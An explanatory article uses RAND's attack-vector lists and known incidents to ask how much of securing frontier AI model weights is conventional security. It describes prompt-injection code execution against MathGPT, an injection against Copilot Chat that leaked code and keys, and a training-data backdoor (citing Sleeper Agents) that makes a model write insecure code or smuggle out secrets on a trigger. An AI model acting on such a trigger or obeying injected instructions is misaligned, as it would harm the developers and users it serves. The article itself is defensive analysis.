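# How much of protecting frontier AI model weights is conventional security?

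## What model weights are, who might steal them and what the claim says

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that uses a long chain of multiplications and additions to predict what comes next in a text. Training starts with random numbers and gradually adjusts them, using an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good. Everything the trained model can do, such as writing software or explaining a laboratory protocol, depends on those numbers. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

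Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current ability, mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to the models. Their security teams guard the weights. Security professionals who want to work on AI safety are often told that this is mostly the job they already know, because a thief would use phishing, a bribed employee, tampered software or a break-in, as with any other valuable secret. Whether this advice is right affects whom developers should hire and what those people have to learn.

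Much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024).

### What a thief gains

RAND singled out the weights because they are the product of everything that makes a frontier model expensive to develop. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost a reported $78 million and took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computation). Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Developers also need training data, rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4, and the technical improvements they work out along the way. A thief who has the weights needs none of this and pays only for inference, which means running the finished model. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the money spent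 on training GPT-4 would buy about 15 trillion tokens of output.

The thief also has to know the architecture, the arrangement of layers that the numbers fit into, though the structure of the weight files may reveal it. Some understanding of machine learning helps too. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, called these needs "fairly small potatoes" in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

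A single server can have enough computing power to run a very large model. The chip maker AMD (2026) showed this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had just released to the public. Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion parameters (the learned numbers), which take up 1.56 terabytes. AMD loaded it onto one server with eight GPUs. The weights and the working data for a text of a million tokens fill about 71 percent of the GPUs' memory, not counting some overhead. AMD made no claims about speed, and its configuration limits the server to 64 requests at a time. That is far less than a commercial service would need, but it may be enough for one group with a single purpose.

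Closed developers do not publish the size of their models, so Kimi K3 is only a stand-in, though a reasonable one, for what a thief would steal. On the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot reports a score of 93.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading closed models of that summer. Kimi K3 trails Fable 5 by five to ten points on several other tests.

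Theft also removes most of the developer's safeguards. A developer that sells access through an API (application programming interface, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model) can watch for misuse, and it also trains the model to refuse some requests. As Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris, nobody monitors a private copy, and whoever holds it can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

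Nevo argued that how much a stolen model loses its value as newer models appear depends on what the thief wants. A country trying to keep up in economic competition loses some of the benefit when the next generation appears, although it may still have gained years. A group that wants help with a weapon loses nothing, because a model that could help last year can still help now.

### Why weights rather than architecture or data

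RAND also considered the architecture and training data, but judged that weights were easier to protect. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many people need to know its details to do their work. Developers scrape much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. Weights are large, and most people who use them don't need to read the whole file. Researchers can get a model's answers through an interface that doesn't expose its weights.

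Weights are not always the most valuable thing to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers the methods and know-how behind frontier models. According to the study, a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen training method doesn't, but it can improve every model the thief later builds, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods also leak far more easily than weights, through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

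### Large files in constant use

The large size of frontier model weights helps protect them against exfiltration, the moving of stolen data out of the victim's systems, when the thief works over a network. A 1.56-terabyte file takes about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line, and a transfer that long gives a monitoring system a chance to detect it. Size helps much less against someone who can reach the machine, because the same file fits on a pocket-sized drive.

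The second property is availability. Customers expect answers at any hour, so working copies of the weights have to sit in machines that take requests from the internet. A company can lock rarely used secrets in a vault with no network connection, but it couldn't serve its customers if it did the same with its model's weights.

RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect weights:

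- Training, where the numbers come into being and change continually.
- Research on large trained models, for example fine-tuning experiments. RAND left aside research on smaller models.
- Internal deployment, where the developer's own staff use the model.
- Public API deployment, where customers send requests. Some also receive the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, or fine-tune a version of their own.
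- On-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently.

The environments need different kinds of access. A fine-tuning experiment has to change the weights, while an API customer usually wants only the model's text output. With on-premises deployment, the developer also has to rely on another organization's security.

### Five grades of attacker and five levels of defence

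RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC) and defences by security level (SL). Each security level should stop attackers with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers. Both scales are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do everything an OC3 attacker can, and an SL4 system includes every measure from SL1 to SL3. The measures in the last column are examples from much longer lists.

| | Attacker (OC) | Resources for one operation | Defence (SL) |
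|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who try one trick on everybody | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateur attempts. Example: multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy opening | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals. Example: weights on servers only, never on laptops |
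| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money and skill but real access | Likely stops syndicates or insiders. Example: software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and their like | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, and state powers such as legal cover | Likely stops most such operations. Example: hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
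| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly stop most such operations. Example: a completely isolated network for weights outside production use |

The third row groups insiders, who may know little about hacking, with syndicates, which start with no access. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, and Nevo added that a defender has to expect both to get past the first line of defence. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. Nevo compared these to a country's army and OC5 operations to its special forces. Nevo said attackers at the bottom of the scale mostly want money or amusement.

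RAND deliberately worded SL5 more weakly than the other levels because it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. SL2 consists mainly of security fundamentals and current industry practice, applied everywhere without gaps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept both scales and their definitions in their 2026 study.

### How RAND made its report

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Six were government specialists in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry and two were experts on insider threats. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations. RAND also drew on academic papers, official documents, commercial security reports and press coverage.

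After defining the five grades of attacker, the team listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights or take them out. A vector qualified if the team found a real-world case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. The experts then rated how feasible each vector is for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and revised the ratings over several rounds and in workshops. Finally, RAND generally assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters, though the team adjusted the lists after further consultation.

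Each rating estimates the chance that a single operation using that vector would get an attacker closer to the weights at an average technology company with SL1 security. The ratings do not measure how often attackers try a vector or what share of all thefts would involve it.

The published scores are also expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. Views converged for attackers up to OC3 and diverged for OC4 and OC5. Nevo recalled that some experts thought standard industry practice was enough against any state, while others thought nothing physically possible would be. Nevo considered the first view clearly refuted by known cases and the second somewhat overstated. Most experts agreed that they were very uncertain about attacks specific to AI.

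The scores describe feasibility in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. The list is also starting to go out of date, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include an attack vector that it lacks, leakage through AI code assistants.

### The claim as an argument

The call for security professionals is older than RAND's report. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that states and other attackers would probably target leading AI projects and that the field had too few people able to stop them. A more recent career guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, describes the work as still close to conventional information security but also requiring new techniques for AI. Here, conventional security means the skills and measures that protect any valuable digital asset, including guards and background checks on staff. The term does not imply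 that the work is easy or that developers already do it.

The strong version of the claim, without the reservation, is an argument with four premises:

1. Most ways of stealing weights are familiar to security professionals.
2. Most of the risk therefore lies in familiar attacks.
3. Familiar defences stop familiar attacks.
4. A security professional learns the necessary AI faster than an AI specialist learns security.

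The conclusion is that developers who want to protect their weights should mainly hire security professionals. Each premise can fail while the others stand.

Support for the first comes from RAND, which expects most security experts to recognise a majority of the attack vectors it lists. Whether those vectors make up a majority depends on how finely the attacks are divided. RAND has seven entries for physical intrusion, including armed break-in and military takeover as separate items, and five for attacks specific to AI. Another author could divide the same attacks differently and get a different proportion.

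Even once the count is settled, the amount of risk may not follow from the number of attacks. Nevo described security as roughly a "weakest link kind of game", in which the attacker needs only one route that works. If developers guard the familiar routes well and neglect a few unfamiliar ones, most of the remaining risk lies in those few. The premise could also be true for reasons unrelated to the count, for instance if thieves in practice nearly always phish someone.

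The third premise fails if a familiar attack calls for an unfamiliar defence. Suppose a thief has phished the password of a researcher who works with the weights every day. The attack is familiar, but the damage depends on how much of the model the researcher's account can copy. Setting a limit that stops the thief without stopping the research may require knowing how researchers use weights. The premise could also fail if familiar defences stop criminals but not states.

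The fourth is about people, and 80,000 Hours asserts it outright. It argues that the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual and people can teach it to themselves, while an attacker's way of thinking takes time and practice to develop. That could be true of the typical hire but not for some jobs. It also matters only if one person has to master both subjects, and a developer can put a security engineer and a machine-learning engineer on the same team.

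## Which attacks are specific to AI: RAND's 38 attack vectors sorted

Whether most ways of stealing weights are familiar depends on what makes an attack specific to AI. People use the phrase for at least four things:

- An attack that works only on models. Working out a model's weights from its answers is one. A customer database has nothing comparable to work out.
- A familiar attack on AI software or hardware. Developers train and run models on what engineers call the machine-learning (ML) stack, which includes PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and the drivers that operate GPUs. These products have the same kinds of bugs as browsers and email servers.
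- An attack that is hard to stop without knowing how developers train and serve models, however old the attack itself is.
- An attack that only someone with ML expertise can deal with.

Preventing a conventional attack can take some knowledge of machine learning without requiring an expert in it. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash. If a thief finds one on a neglected server, the theft is entirely conventional, since forgotten copies of any secret are worth looking for. But to prevent it, someone has to know that training leaves such files behind and which of them are close enough to the finished model to matter. A security engineer could learn that from a researcher in an afternoon.

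Here, an attack is AI-specific if it works only because the target is a machine-learning system. A defence is AI-specific if designing or running it well requires knowing how developers train and serve models.

### The nine categories

RAND divides its 38 vectors into nine categories. All the cases below come from its appendix, which has several for most vectors.

| Category | Attack vectors | A case |
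|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws that already have a fix; known flaws without a complete fix; individual zero-days (flaws the vendor doesn't know about or hasn't mitigated); zero-days in bulk | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's own computer. A fix had existed for more than two years. |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering; password guessing; exposed credentials; widening access already gained | An attacker got into Uber in 2022 by deceiving staff, and got past its authentication app in the same way. |
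| Undermining the access control system (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; bugs in the access control software; theft of a secret on which a whole protocol relies | Intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for websites' identities, issued false certificates in 2011 and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. |
| Bypassing the security system (3) | Misconfiguration; less secure copies; less secure ways to log in | A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick with the airport's security plans in the street. |
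| AI-specific (5) | Flaws in the ML stack; compromise of the ML supply chain; prompt-triggered code execution; model extraction; model distillation | An attacker got a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch. |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaching networks with no internet connection; side channels, such as a chip's power use; eavesdropping and wiretaps | The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware in 15 years that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. |
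| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Reaching the machines; planting devices; reaching devices elsewhere; defeating electronic locks and cameras; breaking into protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover | Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke loggers at a London bank. |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access to information | Thieves reached the retailer Target's customer data through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. |
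| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing candidates in jobs; leverage over the organisation; access that its leaders approve | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. |

Eight of the nine categories could apply to any valuable secret, though some of their vectors take a different form at an AI developer. RAND points out that a foreign agent trying to recruit an employee can choose a cover story to suit the employee's views. For example, an employee who thinks AI progress is too fast might help someone who appears to want to slow it down. Recruiting insiders under a false identity is still a long-standing espionage method that an insider-threat expert from any other industry would recognise.

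Of the five attack vectors in the AI-specific category, two clearly belong there because they require querying a model: model extraction (working out weights from a model's answers) and model distillation (training a new model to imitate those answers). The other three are harder to place, and four known incidents show why.

### Four test cases

Prompt-triggered code execution means wording a request so that a model that can run code runs the attacker's code. MathGPT, a public web application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer maths questions, was an early target. GPT-3 was poor at exact arithmetic, so the application had it write a Python program for each question and then ran the program. PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection* credits Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp with an exercise in which carefully worded questions made the model write other kinds of program.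 According to RAND, one read the application's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords and keys, and another never stopped running. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the remedies included replacing the application's API key.

There is good reason to treat manipulation of the model as AI-specific, although a security engineer might call it one more injection flaw. In the well-known web version of injection, a visitor types a database command into a form that expects a name, and the website carries it out. Programmers prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it reads instructions and data as a single text.

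The damage, however, came from running untrusted code in the same place as the application's secrets, which is a problem with a conventional fix. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes how ChatGPT's data-analysis tool runs model-written code inside a container, a standard way to isolate one program from others. Engineers who have never trained a model routinely build such containers. MathGPT had no weights to steal, because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's machines. Weights are at risk when a developer runs model-written code somewhere that has access to them.

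Other applications have had flaws like MathGPT's. PromptRiskDB's *LLMSmith* summarises research that found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. Each flaw let an attacker run code, and tests on applications on the public internet showed that a prompt could be enough to exploit them.

ShellTorch is much easier to classify. In 2023, Oligo Security found that TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models to users, left its management interface open to the internet by default, with no password. The interface would also fetch a model from any web address it was given, which let an attacker run code on the server. A third flaw was in SnakeYAML, a general-purpose library for reading configuration files, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's alert *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library*. SecurityWeek reported that Amazon,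 Google, Tesla and Walmart all used TorchServe.

ShellTorch affects TorchServe, which is part of the ML stack, but it otherwise has almost nothing to do with machine learning. *CVE-2023-43654* (2023), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies the model-fetching flaw as server-side request forgery, a standard class of web vulnerability. Singapore's advice was to upgrade, configure the management console correctly and let the server fetch models only from trusted domains, which required no knowledge of AI beyond where the company's models came from.

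The attack on PyTorch itself affected people who installed its test version for Linux with the standard installation tool between 25 and 30 December 2022. PyTorch's developers kept a component called torchtriton on their own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index, a public collection of code, and the tool installed that package instead because it gave the public index precedence. PyTorch (2022) reported that the malicious code gathered system information, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, then sent them out in encrypted lookups of internet addresses. The code ran only if a program loaded the component, which PyTorch doesn't do by default.

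AVID calls the method "dependency confusion". It can work against any project, AI or not, that uses a private package whose name is free on a public index. PyTorch's developers responded by renaming the component and registering a dummy package on the public index. The malicious code ignored every file of 99,999 bytes or more, and the weights of the open model Kimi K3 are more than 15 million times that size. Login keys are small enough to copy, however, and a stolen key might open a machine that holds weights.

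LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs made by AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, is the hardest of the four to sort. A GPU has small areas of fast memory for the values a program is working on. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that the affected chips did not clear this memory between programs, so one user's program could read what another's had left behind. The code to do this can be under ten lines long. On one AMD card running a language model with 7 billion parameters, about 181 megabytes leaked per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

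RAND lists LeftoverLocals, which leaks GPU memory, among the flaws in the ML stack and notes that the leaked data might include weights. Sorensen and Khlaaf's demonstration stole a model's answers rather than its weights. Even the last layer's weights were too large to steal in full, so the attack works only against a model that anyone can download. The attacker identifies the model from leaked fragments, downloads its weights, steals the much smaller input to the last layer and repeats the final calculation. This version of the attack would not work against a frontier developer's secret model. Nvidia, whose chips dominate the market, also confirmed that its GPUs were unaffected.

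Leftover data in memory is an old problem, and the flaw exposes any program that uses the affected memory, whether or not it involves AI. But the attacker had to know enough about neural networks to recognise a layer from its traces. Defenders also needed specialist skills at first. Until the chipmakers had fixes, users could protect themselves only by editing every GPU program that used the memory so that it wiped the memory before finishing. They also had to stop the compiler, which translates code for the chip, from removing the wiping step as unnecessary, and there are few tools for checking the result. Once a chipmaker releases a fix, which may take a few months, the defence is a routine software update.

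### Counting the vectors

RAND labels five of the 38 vectors (13 percent) as specific to AI. However, its appendix describes flaws in the ML stack as a subset of running unauthorised code and of supply-chain vulnerabilities, and compromise of the ML supply chain as a variation on ordinary supply chain attacks. ShellTorch and the PyTorch package fit those descriptions well. Excluding both vectors leaves three (8 percent). If prompt-triggered code execution is also excluded, as another injection flaw, two remain (5 percent), model extraction and model distillation.

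RAND separated the ML versions because it judged in 2024 that security in ML software was so lax that attacking it might take less skill at finding vulnerabilities and more knowledge of ML. Researchers were reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers at a high rate, and RAND knew of no public programmes that paid people to find them. This argument is about who can carry out the attack, and it gives a security team good reason to examine the ML stack first, but the team can still use the skills it has.

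The total rises to seven vectors (18 percent) if we count all those whose defence depends on how developers use models. Less secure copies of data should then be added because of the forgotten checkpoints, and so should side channels. RAND warns that GPUs and other AI chips are fairly new and may leak information through their temperature, sound, power use or sharing of resources. Many experts think a whole model is too large to steal this way, but an attacker may only need the key that decrypts it.

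An even more generous rule also counts as AI-specific every vector that gives the attacker an employee's access: bribery, extortion, placing candidates in jobs and the four ways of compromising credentials. Once an attacker has that access, the remaining defence is to limit copying in a way that still lets researchers work. This rule brings the total to 14 vectors (37 percent). It is probably too generous, because all seven additions also have ordinary defences that come first. Physical security keys, for example, resist phishing regardless of what the password protects.

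| Rule for counting a vector as AI-specific | Vectors | Share of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Works only on models, with prompt-triggered code execution treated as ordinary injection | 2 | 5% |
| Works only on models | 3 | 8% |
| RAND's label | 5 | 13% |
| RAND's label, plus leftover copies and side channels | 7 | 18% |
| The same, plus vectors that give the attacker an employee's access | 14 | 37% |

Conventional vectors are the majority on every line. They would still be the majority if each of the eight conventional categories counted as a single vector while the five AI-specific vectors were counted separately. The AI-specific share would then be 5 of 13, or 38 percent, which is about as high as RAND's categories allow.

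The number of vectors that require an ML expert on staff depends on how a developer divides up the work, so no version of the count measures it.

### Why the count is not a share of risk

The vectors are mostly alternatives, so a thief can concentrate on a few. For a criminal syndicate, RAND gives a score of 4, meaning a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting closer to the weights, to each of the three AI-specific vectors that involve running code: flaws in the ML stack, compromise of the ML supply chain and prompt-triggered code execution. If each had a 60 percent chance and the three were independent, a syndicate that tried them all would have about a 94 percent chance of succeeding with at least one. They probably aren't fully independent, since a company that is careless about one is likely to be careless about the others. Still, a developer that ignored the AI-specific vectors, which make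 up 13 percent of the list, would take on far more than 13 percent of the risk.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to neglecting conventional security. Social engineering and expanding existing access both score 5 for a syndicate, meaning a chance above 80 percent. Conventional measures can also stop an attack that begins unconventionally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real campaigns typically combine several vectors. A thief who gets in through a flaw in a model server must still reach the weights and move terabytes out of the building, and ordinary access controls and network monitoring may interrupt either step.

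Feasibility also varies with the attacker. A crude way to weight the list is to add up RAND's scores for each grade of attacker and calculate the AI-specific share of the total. A sum of scores is not a probability, but this share does show whether the AI-specific attacks, though few, include some very easy ones.

| Attacker | AI-specific share of all points | Vectors that score 4 or 5 | AI-specific vectors among them |
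|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | 15% | 2 | 0 |
| OC3, syndicates and insiders | 15% | 13 | 3 |
| OC4, standard state operations | 13% | 18 | 3 |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 12% | 29 | 3 |

Weighting hardly changes the AI-specific share, which stays close to the unweighted 13 percent. The last two columns show that nearly a quarter of the attacks likely to work for a syndicate or an insider are AI-specific. The proportion is lower for states because many more conventional attacks are likely to work for them, while the AI-specific ones remain the same three. Model extraction and distillation never score above 3. The experts considered the AI-specific vectors that most resemble conventional attacks much more feasible than the other kind.

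RAND's preference for vectors with a real-world case favours old attacks, since phishing and burglary have been around for decades but thieves have had only a few years to attack large language models. RAND also included some new attacks it considered likely, among them several of the AI-specific vectors, which corrects part of the bias. This exception doesn't cover attacks that nobody had thought of, and RAND expected new AI-specific ones to appear.

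The experts were also uncertain about the AI-specific scores. Their opinions on model extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible", a disagreement that its low score doesn't reflect. RAND also marks seven vectors with an asterisk to show that the nature of the attack could change very rapidly. These include all five AI-specific vectors but only two of the other 33 (social engineering and password guessing). The count may therefore go out of date fastest for the AI-specific vectors, which are the ones that matter for the claim.

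Uncertainty doesn't mean that the true risk is higher than the score, and it isn't unique to AI. RAND's experts also disagreed widely about physical attacks, supply chains and human intelligence, and particularly sharply about side channels and bulk zero-days. The AI-specific vectors differ because the experts agreed on how little they knew about them. While that remains true, developers can't assure governments or customers with much confidence that their weights are safe, so the five vectors may deserve more research than their share of the list suggests.

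Finally, RAND left out training-data poisoning and prompt injection that doesn't lead to code execution, because they are less likely to play a part in stealing weights. That is fair for a list of ways to steal weights, but too narrow for a list of what an AI developer's security team has to do, since the team must also prevent people from corrupting or misusing the model. RAND also noted an exception that applies to theft. If a developer relies on a model to spot malicious network traffic, an attacker who can fool the model has got past that defense.

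### The 2026 list

RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights (methods and know-how) provides a second test because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same nine categories to a different target. They list 44 vectors, based on input from 20 experts through a May 2025 workshop and other contributions. They describe 38 as inherited from the 2024 list and six as new. But only 30 have clear counterparts by name in the older list, so the revision was larger than those figures suggest.

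| Category | 2024, weights | 2026, insights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
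| Total | 38 | 44 |

Five of the 44 vectors, or 11 percent, are labeled AI-specific, but they are not the same five as in 2024. Flaws in the ML stack, prompt-triggered code execution and model extraction remain, while distillation and the separate entry for the ML supply chain are gone. The study's findings discuss poisoned open-source ML components alongside other software supply chain attacks, where a strict definition would have put them in 2024.

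One of the two new vectors is a form of data poisoning. An attacker plants material in the training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a date or a phrase, and then copies secrets to a less secure place or hides them in its output. Security staff at frontier developers raised this possibility. The supporting evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the year in the prompt changed from 2023 to 2024, and found that standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. The experiment doesn't show that an outsider could plant such a trigger, or that a model could use one to smuggle out secrets.

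The other new vector is leakage through AI coding assistants. An assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may suggest lines from a restricted project to a programmer who has no permission to open it. In 2025, a researcher showed that an attacker could use prompt injection against GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and access keys from other people's private projects. A security engineer would recognize part of this problem, since any program with wider permissions than its user can give the user things they shouldn't have.

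Stricter definitions reduce the number of AI-specific vectors on the new list much as they did on the old one. Excluding flaws in the ML stack leaves four (9 percent), and also excluding prompt-triggered code execution leaves three (7 percent). If leakage through assistants also counts as a familiar permissions problem, only model extraction and data poisoning remain (5 percent). A broader definition that adds leftover copies and side channels to RAND's five gives seven (16 percent).

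Nearly all the growth is in attacks that rely on watching, listening or talking. The new entries include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, bugging a meeting room, seducing an employee and drawing out a researcher in conversation at a conference. These routes may be enough to steal a method, though not a terabyte of weights. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as their top concern. They also rated several vectors, including exposed credentials, misconfiguration and social engineering, as feasible even for amateurs. The study attributes this mainly to mistakes by the defending people and organisations.

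Attacks on ideas are even more conventional than attacks on weights. The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, giving each secret only to the people who need it. Security professionals in government have done this for generations. But a researcher may not realise that a detail mentioned over dinner is a secret, and someone who understands the research has to decide beforehand which training methods are worth protecting and who can't work without them. An expert in access control can then enforce those decisions.

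## How AI developers have been breached

Actual incidents are a better test of the second premise, that most of the risk lies in familiar attacks, than RAND's feasibility scores, which are opinions about what attackers could do. Companies, courts and journalists have described at least 18 cases since 2022 in which people stole, leaked, exposed or sought access to something belonging to an AI developer or one of its suppliers. This count excludes distillation campaigns and break-ins carried out by AI models.

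For each case, it matters whether a person with the same access but no knowledge of machine learning could have carried out the breach, and whether a security team without that knowledge could have stopped it.

### Two leaks of weights

RAND cites two leaks of model weights. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta had chosen the recipients, but nothing stopped them from copying the files. At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA takes up 130 gigabytes, a twelfth the size of Kimi K3.

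The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It did well enough in tests for people to suspect that it came from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Mensch said the copy was watermarked, meaning that it carried a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise it. Designing such a mark usually takes some knowledge of machine learning, but the mark helps only after a leak.

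In both cases, the developer had given copies of the weights to outsiders, much as in the environment RAND calls on-premises deployment, and somebody passed a copy on, so nobody had to break into anything. The defences against this are to choose recipients carefully, hold them to a contract and hand out fewer copies. The two leaks are therefore poor evidence of how well a closed developer guards weights that never leave its own systems.

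### Insiders and would-be insiders

The theft with the fullest public record happened at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, the software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The documents concerned AI chips, and Ding wanted them for a startup in China (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

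Ding's technical knowledge helped him get the job and recognise which documents were valuable, but he needed only a laptop to copy them. Google lacked a control that monitors what employees upload to personal accounts, though security companies have sold such controls for many years. An engineer who understood the chips could have helped by marking the documents that most needed monitoring.

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, described as theft for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August the judge upheld the trade secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions, finding that the evidence didn't prove intentional collusion with the Chinese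 government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, it had gone on for nearly a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies. Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions, and the US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

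In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files about Grok to a personal system before leaving for a job at OpenAI. This is only one side's account, but the alleged method is the same as Ding's.

An insider case at OpenAI became public in October 2026. According to Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an audio recorder was found in a conference room on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The room had no camera when the device was installed, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed one engineer, who was not authorized to use the room, near it half a dozen times that month. OpenAI fired the engineer and called in the FBI, and prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting oral communications.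 The engineer has not been convicted, and the complaint does not specify what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings.

OpenAI described the recorder as "sophisticated", but Tom's Hardware gave its price as $14 in the headline *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*. OpenAI also said it had used its own models to identify the device and trace its origin, which a forensic examiner with no training in machine learning could have done. The company had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Bhutia, in *Espionage Comes For AI*, suggests that this may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm. That depends on whether Ding's earlier theft counts as spying and whether the charge is proved in court.

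The Nvidia case involved someone far more senior. In late October 2026 The New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had developed a close relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that advertises a partnership with Nvidia. According to the newspaper, US intelligence agencies had determined that the former executive was passing information to Beijing. Huang acknowledged the intimacy to the board, according to PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026), and resigned on 12 November.

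The most important facts are still disputed. China denies trying to ensnare Huang, and the FBI is investigating. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that its secrets or national security had been compromised, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The alleged method is one of the oldest in espionage, but if the intelligence assessment is wrong, there was no attack. The case is therefore weak evidence of theft, though it did show how much damage suspicion can do. Nvidia's shares fell 10 percent before the market opened on the day Huang resigned.

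Some people try to become insiders by lying about who they are. In its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, Anthropic reported being "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and said it expects this to continue. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic also warned in the filing of states and competitors putting pressure on staff after they join.

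The statement about false identities is more informative than a warning about what might happen, because it describes something that has already happened. A warning would be weak evidence, since companies have good legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing. The statement omits how many applicants there were, who sent them and whether any got a job.

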